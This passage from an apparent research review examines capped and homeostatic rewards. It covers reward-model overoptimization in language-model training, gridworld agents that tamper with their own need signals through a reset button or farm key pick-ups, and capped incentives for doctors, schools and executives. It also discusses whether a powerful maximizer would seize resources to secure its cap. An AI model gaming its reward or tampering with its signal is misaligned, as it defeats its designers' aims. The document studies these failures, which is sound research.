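| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
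| Score clipped to a moving range | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of the running average score worked no better than using the raw reward. As the language model finds higher-scoring answers, the average rises and raises the ceiling, so there is always more to gain. Fixed ceilings worked better. With a cap such as min(r, 5), where r is the raw score, lowering the ceiling had a similar effect to strengthening the drift penalty, which reduced the reward model's scores while the trained model won more comparisons.

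Capping rewards has at least two effects, and only one has much to do with satiation. The other is to stabilize training with PPO, which relies on a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. Large rewards make the critic's predictions erratic and cause abrupt changes in the language model. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the critic's prediction target, but the limit is one million at the settings they used, so their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. When they switched to a training algorithm with no critic, the sigmoid they used to cap rewards helped less.

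They repeated the comparison on four base models with a different dataset. With the raw reward, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed partway through training, while the sigmoid kept both stable. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward caused no collapse and the sigmoid made little difference. Two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of answers. One preferred the sigmoid-trained Gemma2-2B in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5% in that experiment.

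The sigmoid did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly extended how long the model stayed good, which gives developers more time to stop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists related methods, including one that builds rewards from comparisons within a group of answers. They think reshaping a reward can't withstand very aggressive optimization, so developers should combine it with limits on drift.

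### When quality rises and then falls

In these experiments, quality rises and then falls as the model is optimized further for reward. A graph of true utility with a bliss point has the same shape, but the language model results are poor evidence that people can have too much of something.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

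best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends down later. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). Halving β while keeping α the same doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more training data also gave higher gold scores. A satiation point is a property of the judge, and the same gold model was the judge throughout these experiments. It gave higher scores to answers optimized against better proxies, so the lower peaks were not its satiation point. Gao and colleagues expect that the gold score falls mainly because the proxies fail on answers unlike those they were trained on.

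Dai and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their proxies agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when all the words in the answers fitted the reward model's training examples, and on 58.1% when some words did not fit. Guessing would give 50%. Answers with words that did not fit became more common as training went on. When their method kept the chatbot to words that fitted, the gold reward continued to rise along with the proxy.

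Errors in the proxy can also make a curve flatter without making it fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings only half a point of quality on average. Readers could easily mistake this flatter slope for diminishing returns.

A reward model can also be wrong because it hasn't learned a real satiation point. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better. It would keep rewarding length past the point where people stop preferring longer answers.

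To tell whether a peak comes from reward model errors, developers could collect new human comparisons at the peak, train a new reward model on them and continue training. If quality rises again, people were not yet satiated. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting training over the same total distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. If quality doesn't rise again even though the new reward model judges the new answers accurately, satiation becomes more plausible.

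Developers could also change the attribute directly, for example by writing versions of the same answer that differ only in length, and ask people to rate them. A satiation point should show up at about the same length whichever reward model or training method produced the answers. Holding the other qualities fixed helps because losing them can also cause a peak. In the version of the 100-unit example where people never have enough x, true utility still peaks at 96 units of x because they also need some y.

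Moskovitz and colleagues' proxy points could have any of these causes. For instance, a model may lose variety as it matches the reference wording more closely, and variety was included in their quality measure but not in METEOR. The proxy points also moved when the researchers considered both rewards together, which would be surprising if each were simply the point where people have had enough of one thing.

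If a cap is needed because the reward model is unreliable, a better model justifies a higher cap. But if it is needed because people have had enough of what is being rewarded, the cap should stay where it is even when the reward model improves.

### Rewards for meeting a need

A reward can also have a limit built in from the start. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define rewards as outcomes that fulfill physiological needs. In their model, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes it, an animal's internal state is a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. The *drive* D is the distance from this point to the desired set point. The reward for a step is the reduction in drive:

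reward at step t = D(t) − D(t + 1)

Suppose an animal is 10 units short of food. It eats 4 units, gets 2 units hungrier, and then eats 7. Its drive goes from 10 to 6, 8 and 1, and its rewards are 4, −2 and 7, which add up to 9. This is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because the values in between cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀. The animal can't get more by becoming hungry and eating again, since it loses as much from the hunger as it gains from the meal.

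Reinforcement learning usually multiplies each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The bound still holds under this discounting. With γ = 0.9, the animal's total is 4 − 1.8 + 5.67, or 7.87. Discounting also favors meeting a need sooner. Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

In the 100-unit example, a designer could set the drive to the distance between x and 40. The distance starts at 20, so the maximizer can earn at most 20 points, by reaching x = 40. It loses a point for each unit beyond that, whereas a capped reward would stay the same. If the resulting amount of x has a standard deviation of 5, the maximizer commits exactly 40 units, since committing more makes overshooting more likely. People get 69.0 points on average, compared with 40 under a capped reward, which would lead the maximizer to commit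 everything. The maximizer could still destroy y without penalty, and it would have a reason to use y to control x more precisely.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2025) proposes safety benchmarks in small grid worlds that emphasize homeostatic and bounded objectives. Such objectives are meant to give an agent less reason to take extreme actions.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

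The bound on homeostatic reward limits how much an agent can gain by gaming it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this limit is enough to keep an agent on task. In the main environment, DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent sees only a small area in front of it. Reaching the goal earns nearly 1 point if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it takes all 640 steps.

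Metoyer gave an agent three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows with every step. A new view relieves the first slightly, a pick-up fully relieves the second, and opening or closing a door fully relieves the third. The drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, which is 0.75 at the start, and the agent's reward is the task reward plus the reduction in drive. In half of the main runs, a button that normally did nothing reset all three needs to zero.

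The agents learned with PPO for 2 million steps. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with a success rate of at least 90%. "Normalized" means the algorithm rescaled its learning signal within each small batch of experience, which is common practice. The second task, KeyCorridor, also involves a key and a locked door.

| Task and growth of needs per step | Normalized | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
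|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | No | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Yes | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | No | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, agents with the button solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

Solving the task would still have earned more than only pressing the button. An agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75 however often it presses the button. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, an agent that presses once and then reaches the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions, gets at least 1.69 without discounting. Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and adding up its rewards. With the button available, the best solutions involved pressing it once or twice and then solving the task, and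 they earned at least 1.46 after discounting.

In one DoorKey setting without the button, where needs grew by 1/20 per step, the shortest path earned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts, because needs built up along the way. A path that also dropped the key once and picked it up again earned more than 0.75 on all of them.

### What the agents did instead

Metoyer calls the result *wireheading*, or tampering with one's own reward signal, but the agents didn't press the button obsessively. In DoorKey, they pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with the 14% expected from choosing at random among the seven available actions. Their choices stayed close to random overall. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and most attempts ran almost to the time limit. They kept their needs low and received 93% to 96% of the maximum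 possible drive reward.

Metoyer suggests an explanation, which he didn't test. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75 points without any learning. The drive reward then does nothing to guide it towards the key, the door or the goal. The frequent small rewards from pressing may also drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal when the algorithm rescales them together.

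The training logs fit this account. Nearly every agent with the button reached the goal by chance, at a median of about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 partly learned the task before their success declined, and the other 70 never learned it.

With normalized training in DoorKey, agents that had only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to all 20. Adding the button as well, which let agents satisfy the needs themselves, lowered it to 1, worse than with the task reward alone.

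Some agents without the button found another exploit, dropping the key and picking it up again, which Metoyer calls *farming*. In DoorKey with normalized training, farming became more common as needs grew faster. None of 20 agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Farming gave them far less reward than solving the task, because the other two needs stayed almost at their maximum. When Metoyer instead gave a fixed bonus for each event, with no limit on the total, all 20 agents farmed, averaging about 297 pick-ups per attempt. These agents trained without normalization, and without it none of the agents with bounded needs farmed.

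### A price on the button

Metoyer then charged agents for each press, in DoorKey with needs growing by 1/160 per step and normalized training.

| Price per press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 points per press, eight presses lose more than the 0.75 points that the drive reward can give at most. With a penalty of 0.01, an agent could press 74 times and still gain reward overall, and most agents kept pressing and failed. The higher penalty worked, but agents learned more slowly than in runs without a button.

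Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified version of the task, a perfect agent would stop pressing the button once the penalty for pressing it rose above about 0.011. Without a penalty, the button was worth only about 0.012 points to that agent. The button therefore offered little to an agent that could already solve the task, yet it stopped nearly every learning agent from solving it. The penalty that worked was somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 and depended on this task and learner, so the result doesn't show how large a penalty other systems would need.

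### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down his predictions before every round of experiments except the first. He groups them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. In one of the failures, he expected only 3 of 20 agents to solve the task at a price of 0.1, but all 20 did.

He had also devised a formula for how tempting farming is, based on how fast needs grow, how strongly the agent discounts the future and how large the drive reward is. Of the three, only how fast needs grow affected farming as predicted. He thought agents might settle into farming before ever finding the goal, so he started some of them in the goal room early in training. Of these, 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 that started in the usual place. He also expected farming in KeyCorridor, but agents there picked up the key repeatedly only early in training.

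The prediction that needs that grow back would create urgency and speed up learning also failed. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. Exploring for its own sake didn't help much either. When Metoyer kept only the need to explore, agents did worse than those with a standard bonus for seeing new views. The advantage of the full set of needs came mainly from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which Metoyer had chosen as steps towards the goal.

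### How far the result goes

The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration, though it may matter a great deal when the failing agents act almost at random. The button was always within reach, and pressing it usually carried no penalty. In a real system, tampering might take effort or skill, which would act like a penalty.

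The comparison between solving and failing came after the experiments and wasn't among the registered predictions. It also assumes that an agent can see the whole layout, but the trained agents saw only a small part of it. Because of a bug in the code, the agents got no credit for doors during the first training episode in each copy of the environment, though this can't affect the limit on total reward.

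Metoyer's agents also could not overfill a need, because each need stops at zero. A second pick-up right after the first earns almost nothing and does no harm. The experiments therefore test whether an agent games a bounded signal, but not whether it would stop at a set point when more was within reach. To test that in the 100-unit example, a researcher could start an agent at 40 units of x, make the other 60 units easy to take, and have any excess lower its reward.

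## Capped targets in medicine, schools and firms

Health services, school systems and companies often pay or judge people by a measure that stops counting above a certain level, while other parts of the job earn nothing. Someone who has reached that cap is in the same position as the maximizer with 40 units of x. They might put their spare effort into the neglected parts of the job or another target that still counts, or they might rest. They might also find a way around the cap.

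### Paying doctors up to a threshold

In April 2004, the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) report in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* that up to a quarter of doctors' income depended on 146 indicators, 76 of them clinical. Most of the clinical indicators measured the share of a group of patients who had received some kind of care, such as a blood pressure check.

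On most indicators, a practice earned nothing until it had reached 40% of the patients. Above that, it earned more points as the share rose, up to an upper threshold that varied between indicators. If an indicator carries P points and has an upper threshold U, a practice that reaches a share s of its patients, where s is at least 40%, earns

points = P × (min(s, U) − 0.4) / (U − 0.4).

In 2007 each point was worth £125, adjusted for the number of patients and how common the disease was. The maximum of 1,000 points came to £31,000 per doctor.

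Suppose an indicator is worth 10 points, the upper threshold is 90%, and a practice has 200 patients with the disease. The first 80 patients who meet the indicator earn the practice nothing, the next 100 earn it £12.50 each, and the last 20 earn it nothing.

Those last 20 patients would benefit from the care as much as the others would. In the 100-unit example the cap was at the satiation point, but here it is only where the health service stops paying. The health service had some reason not to pay for every patient, because a treatment that helps most people can harm a few, as aggressive lowering of blood sugar seems to have done in the ACCORD trial.

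Doctors could also exclude patients from the calculation if they judged the care inappropriate for them. If the practice in the example has treated 170 of its 200 patients (85%), it can reach the threshold by treating 10 more or by excluding 12 untreated patients, since 170 out of 188 is just over 90%. Doran and colleagues report that in 2005–06 doctors excluded about 3% of patients from indicators that involved measuring something and 13% from those that involved treatment. Many patients can't tolerate a drug or don't want it, so the difference isn't evidence of gaming.

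### Paid and unpaid care

Campbell and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, used medical records and patient questionnaires to track 42 practices in 1998 and 2003, before the pay-for-performance scheme began, and in 2005 and 2007, after it had started. Care for asthma and diabetes improved faster between 2003 and 2005 than it had before, but care for heart disease did not. By 2007, improvement had slowed for all three conditions, and the parts of care that the scheme did not reward had got worse for patients with asthma or heart disease.

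Doran and colleagues studied more practices and more kinds of care, using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They chose 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme paid for. For each activity, they extended the trend from the three years before the scheme and compared it with what doctors did. In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities rose above trend, by up to 37.7 percentage points, while the unpaid ones as a group stayed on trend.

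Then the paid activities leveled off. By the third year, 14 were still above trend and six had fallen below it. The unpaid activities had fallen below trend as a group, and the nine of them that involved measuring something were on average 5.6 points lower than predicted.

Unpaid care slipped after the paid activities had stopped improving much, so there is no sign that doctors moved effort from the targets they had already met to unpaid care. If they had simply been too busy with the targets to do anything else, unpaid care should have suffered most in the first year, when paid care was improving fastest. Doctors may also have had little effort to move. The cap removes the reason to improve further, but a practice still has to check its patients' blood pressure every year to stay at the threshold.

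The losses were small, and unpaid care was still improving, only more slowly than before the scheme. Whether the scheme caused the shortfall depends on whether the old trends would have continued without it. Doran and colleagues tested their method by using the first two years to predict the third, all before payments began, and the predictions were close. But that test forecast only one year, and their main comparison needed a forecast of four. Improvement might have slowed anyway, as it did for the six paid activities that fell below trend. Because the scheme started everywhere at once, there were no unpaid practices to compare with.

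Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies and could calculate effects from 11. The median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above trend one year after payment began, but only 0.7 points above after three years. Practices gained least where they were already doing well, which is what a ceiling would produce. Care that earned no payment was 1.9 points below trend after three years, but this figure seems to come from the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues studied, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

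The clearest loss was in continuity of care, or how consistently patients see the same doctor. Campbell and colleagues found that it dropped as soon as the scheme started and stayed at the lower level. A second analysis by the same group, which *The impact of remuneration, extrinsic and intrinsic incentives* (2025) summarizes, compared patients' answers in 2003 and 2007. Patients reported no significant change in communication, coordination or overall satisfaction, but found it harder to get an appointment with their usual doctor.

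Continuity therefore fell while practices were filling their targets and didn't recover when the targets were nearly full. A likely reason is that nurses had taken over more of the care of long-term conditions, and a practice that has moved its diabetic patients to a nurse's clinic has no reason to move them back when the clinic reaches its threshold. Incentives to offer rapid appointments, which are often with whichever doctor is free, may also have contributed.

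### When the payments stopped

The health service later dropped some indicators, which is like lowering their caps to zero. In 2011 it removed eight because practices had reached a ceiling on them, although doctors were still supposed to provide the care.

Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, followed six of these indicators in 644 practices, along with two that had lost their payments in 2006. Doctors mostly carried on as before, and in the year after payment for it ended they still checked the blood pressure of 92 to 94% of patients with heart disease, diabetes or stroke. Kontopantelis and colleagues suggested that the health service could get more from the same money by moving payments to new activities once the old ones had become routine.

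However, the scheme still paid partly or indirectly for every activity in that study. For instance, it continued to pay for controlling patients' blood pressure, and doctors can't show that blood pressure is under control without measuring it.

Later removals of incentives were cleaner tests. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK* explains that in 2014 the health service dropped 40 indicators worth 35% of the payments and moved most of the money into fixed sums per patient. Practices as a whole kept most of the income but no longer earned more by doing more. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018) compares 12 indicators that lost their payments with six that kept them, and finds an immediate decline in the 12. Some of the decline was probably in record-keeping, because a doctor who is no longer paid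 for advising smokers to quit may still give the advice without recording it. But doctors also ordered fewer laboratory tests, and laboratory records don't depend on doctors' record-keeping.

Scotland ended the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones. The studies of the scheme's introduction had lacked such a control group. Recorded quality fell in Scotland relative to England on most measures.

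Across all the withdrawals that Ho and colleagues could analyze, the median indicator was 10.7 points below trend after one year and 12.8 points below after three. Over three years, performance fell by 46 points on complex tasks such as screening diabetic patients' feet, which usually need a separate appointment, but by less than 3 points on treatments such as flu vaccination. Uptake of health checks for people with serious mental illness changed immediately when payment stopped and again when it returned, according to *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*.

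So doctors do respond to whether the next patient earns them anything, which suggests that some of them also ease off at an upper threshold. None of these studies shows what they did with the time they freed up. They could have treated other patients, spent longer with each one or gone home earlier.

General practices in Tower Hamlets, east London, could leave the national scheme without losing money if they joined a local one that promoted more holistic care, and 29 of the 36 did so. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found a small but statistically significant drop in these practices' performance on the national indicators. This seems a minor loss if holistic care improved, but the national data don't measure holistic care. The practices also chose whether to leave, and the study covers only two years.

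### A pass mark for each pupil

The American No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 judged schools by the share of pupils who scored at or above a "proficient" level. A pupil who reached that level counted as one pass, however far above it she scored, so each pupil's score was capped. Any pupil below it counted as zero, whether she missed it by a little or a lot.

Under this pass-mark rule, extra teaching adds most to the school's reward when a pupil is close to the mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a pupil's score varies around her expected score with a standard deviation of 5, and one more hour of help raises her expected score by a point. The table shows what that hour adds to the school's reward under the pass mark and under a plain cap, min(score, 60), which gives credit for every point up to 60.

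| Expected score | Chance of passing | Gain in chance of passing | Gain in capped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 1.00 |
| 55 | 15.9% | 5.3 points | 0.82 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 7.9 points | 0.46 |
| 65 | 84.1% | 4.4 points | 0.14 |
| 75 | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 0.00 |

Under the pass mark, an hour with the pupil at 60 adds more than sixty times as much to the school's credit as an hour with the pupil at 45. Under the plain cap, the school would help the pupil at 45. Both rules give the school almost no reason to keep teaching the pupil at 75. The cap explains why strong pupils might miss out, but weak pupils miss out because the school gets no credit for their progress until they pass.

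Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, compared fifth graders in Chicago's public schools tested after No Child Left Behind took effect with earlier fifth graders who had done equally well in third grade. Pupils in the middle of the range gained in both reading and math. The weakest pupils did not score higher in either subject, and the evidence on the strongest was mixed. Sixth graders showed a related pattern after Chicago introduced a similar reform in 1996.

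Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the pass mark determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. If the mark in the table were raised to 75, an hour of teaching would be best used on the strongest pupil.

They inferred the teachers' behavior from test scores, so weak pupils may have had as much extra help as the others and learned less from it. The whole city changed its rules at once, so comparing year groups can't fully separate the effect of the rules from anything else that changed that year. But the same pattern after two reforms six years apart makes a coincidence less likely. If their interpretation is right, teachers moved the effort they no longer needed for the strongest pupils to those who could still earn the school a pass. For the pupils who couldn't, the school was in effect leaving an attribute out of its objective.

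British doctors also have a pass mark for each patient. One indicator counts patients whose blood pressure is no higher than 150/90, so a practice earns more by lowering one patient's systolic pressure from 155 to 149 than by lowering another's from 200 to 160, although the second patient may well benefit more.

### Bonuses with an upper limit

Many companies pay their executives a bonus that depends on the year's profit and stops growing at some level. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, studied these plans at large American industrial companies. The most that a company could put into its bonus pool was

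B = p × min(U′, max(E − L, 0)),

where E is profit for the year, L is the level it has to exceed, U′ is the most excess profit that counts and p is the share paid out.

Managers can't easily change how much profit a company makes over several years, but they have some choice over which year it appears in. They can delay a delivery at the end of the year or choose how to value inventory. Accountants call the gap between reported profit and cash flow *accruals*. Healy assumed that the part of accruals that managers choose must add up to zero over their time at the company, so profit they postpone has to appear later.

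Suppose a company's bonus pool is 2% of profit above $100 million, and only the first $50 million of excess counts. The company makes $180 million this year and $120 million next year, and managers can shift up to $20 million between the two. If they shift nothing, the pool gets $1 million this year and $400,000 next year. If they postpone $20 million, they report $160 million this year and $140 million next year, and the pool gets $1 million and then $800,000. Underreporting this year's profit therefore adds $400,000 to the pool over the two years.

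Healy also expected managers to postpone profit when it was too far below L to reach it, because they would get no bonus that year anyway. Accountants call this "taking a bath". Between the two limits, he expected them to bring profit forward.

His data covered 94 companies and 1,527 company-years. The plan had an upper limit in 447 of those company-years. As the theory predicts, accruals were lower when either limit applied than when neither did. Changes in inventory raised reported profit by an average of 0.8% of the company's assets in years past the upper limit, compared with 2.5% in years between the limits.

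This could happen without deliberate manipulation. An unexpected surge in demand can push a company past the limit, bringing in cash and reducing inventory. Healy therefore compared companies past their upper limit with companies that had similar cash flows but no upper limit. Accruals were lower at the capped companies in nine of ten comparisons. When profit was below the cap, accruals were higher at the capped companies, again in nine of ten. A surge in demand should affect both kinds of company alike, so it can't easily explain these results.

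Another of Healy's tests failed to show that managers past a limit tended to switch to accounting methods that lowered profit. He suggested that changing a method is more costly than adjusting accruals, since companies rarely switch back a year later.

*Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* explains that later studies disagree. Holthausen and colleagues (1995) could not replicate Healy's finding of a bath, but they did find that executives whose bonuses had reached the maximum held reported profit down. Gaver and colleagues (1995) found the opposite of Healy's pattern. Their result suggests that managers smooth profit, reporting less in good years and more in bad ones. Smoothing and the bonus theory both predict that managers will postpone profit in very good years, so telling them apart at the upper end requires comparing companies with and without bonus caps.

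These studies measure when profit appeared in the accounts, and Healy assumed that managers' choices about accruals did not affect production, so the studies can't show whether managers worked less after reaching the limit. They suggest that managers used some of the slack to collect more of the same reward in another year, and that this reduced the accuracy of the accounts, which the bonus formula leaves out.

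They could do this because the cap applied to each year separately and they could move profit between years. In the 100-unit example, if x could be stored and the maximizer's cap of 40 reset every year, a maximizer with 40 units would want more whenever it expected a shortage the next year. Doctors can't do this, because this year's surplus blood pressure checks don't count towards next year's target.

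Some managers could also raise the cap. The oil company Gulf limited its 1980 bonus pool to 10% of dividends. Healy notes that such limits give managers a reason to pay higher dividends once they reach the cap. Shareholders may welcome this, since managers otherwise tend to keep too much cash in the company. A cap tied to something the proxy leaves out can therefore direct the slack towards what was left out.

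Companies still cap bonuses, despite decades of research on the side effects. Bonham (2019) writes in *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation* that payments that start at a threshold and stop rising at a maximum are pervasive in executive pay.

### People as stand-ins for a maximizer

Doctors, teachers and managers differ from a maximizer in ways that make caps look safer. They get tired, which works like a small penalty on effort, so they usually stop when they have nothing more to earn. They also care about things that the reward omits. A doctor may vaccinate the 181st patient because it is good for the patient, acting on this secondary aim when payment no longer depends on the choice. After payments for treatments stopped, practices still treated nearly as many patients. A maximizer would do this only if its designers had given it a similar aim.

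People also have limited power. A medical practice can't take over a nearby hospital to become slightly more certain of meeting its vaccination target, and no one would expect its doctors to want to. Data on people are therefore little help in predicting whether an agent with far more power would keep taking resources to make sure it had reached its cap.

In other respects, evidence from people makes caps look worse than they might be for a maximizer. Doctors' unpaid care may have slipped because of habits that outlasted their purpose, and a maximizer that made the least change needed to fill its cap would have none. People also respond to pressures outside the reward formula. Healy acknowledges that managers choose accruals partly because of taxes, politics and loan agreements.

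The managers' case probably carries over best, if Healy was right about the upper limit. Postponing profit requires only that an agent wants more reward, understands the formula and can move the rewarded quantity to where it still counts. A more capable agent would presumably be better at this. Doctors' behavior after their payments ended carries over worst, because it depended on their existing values and habits.
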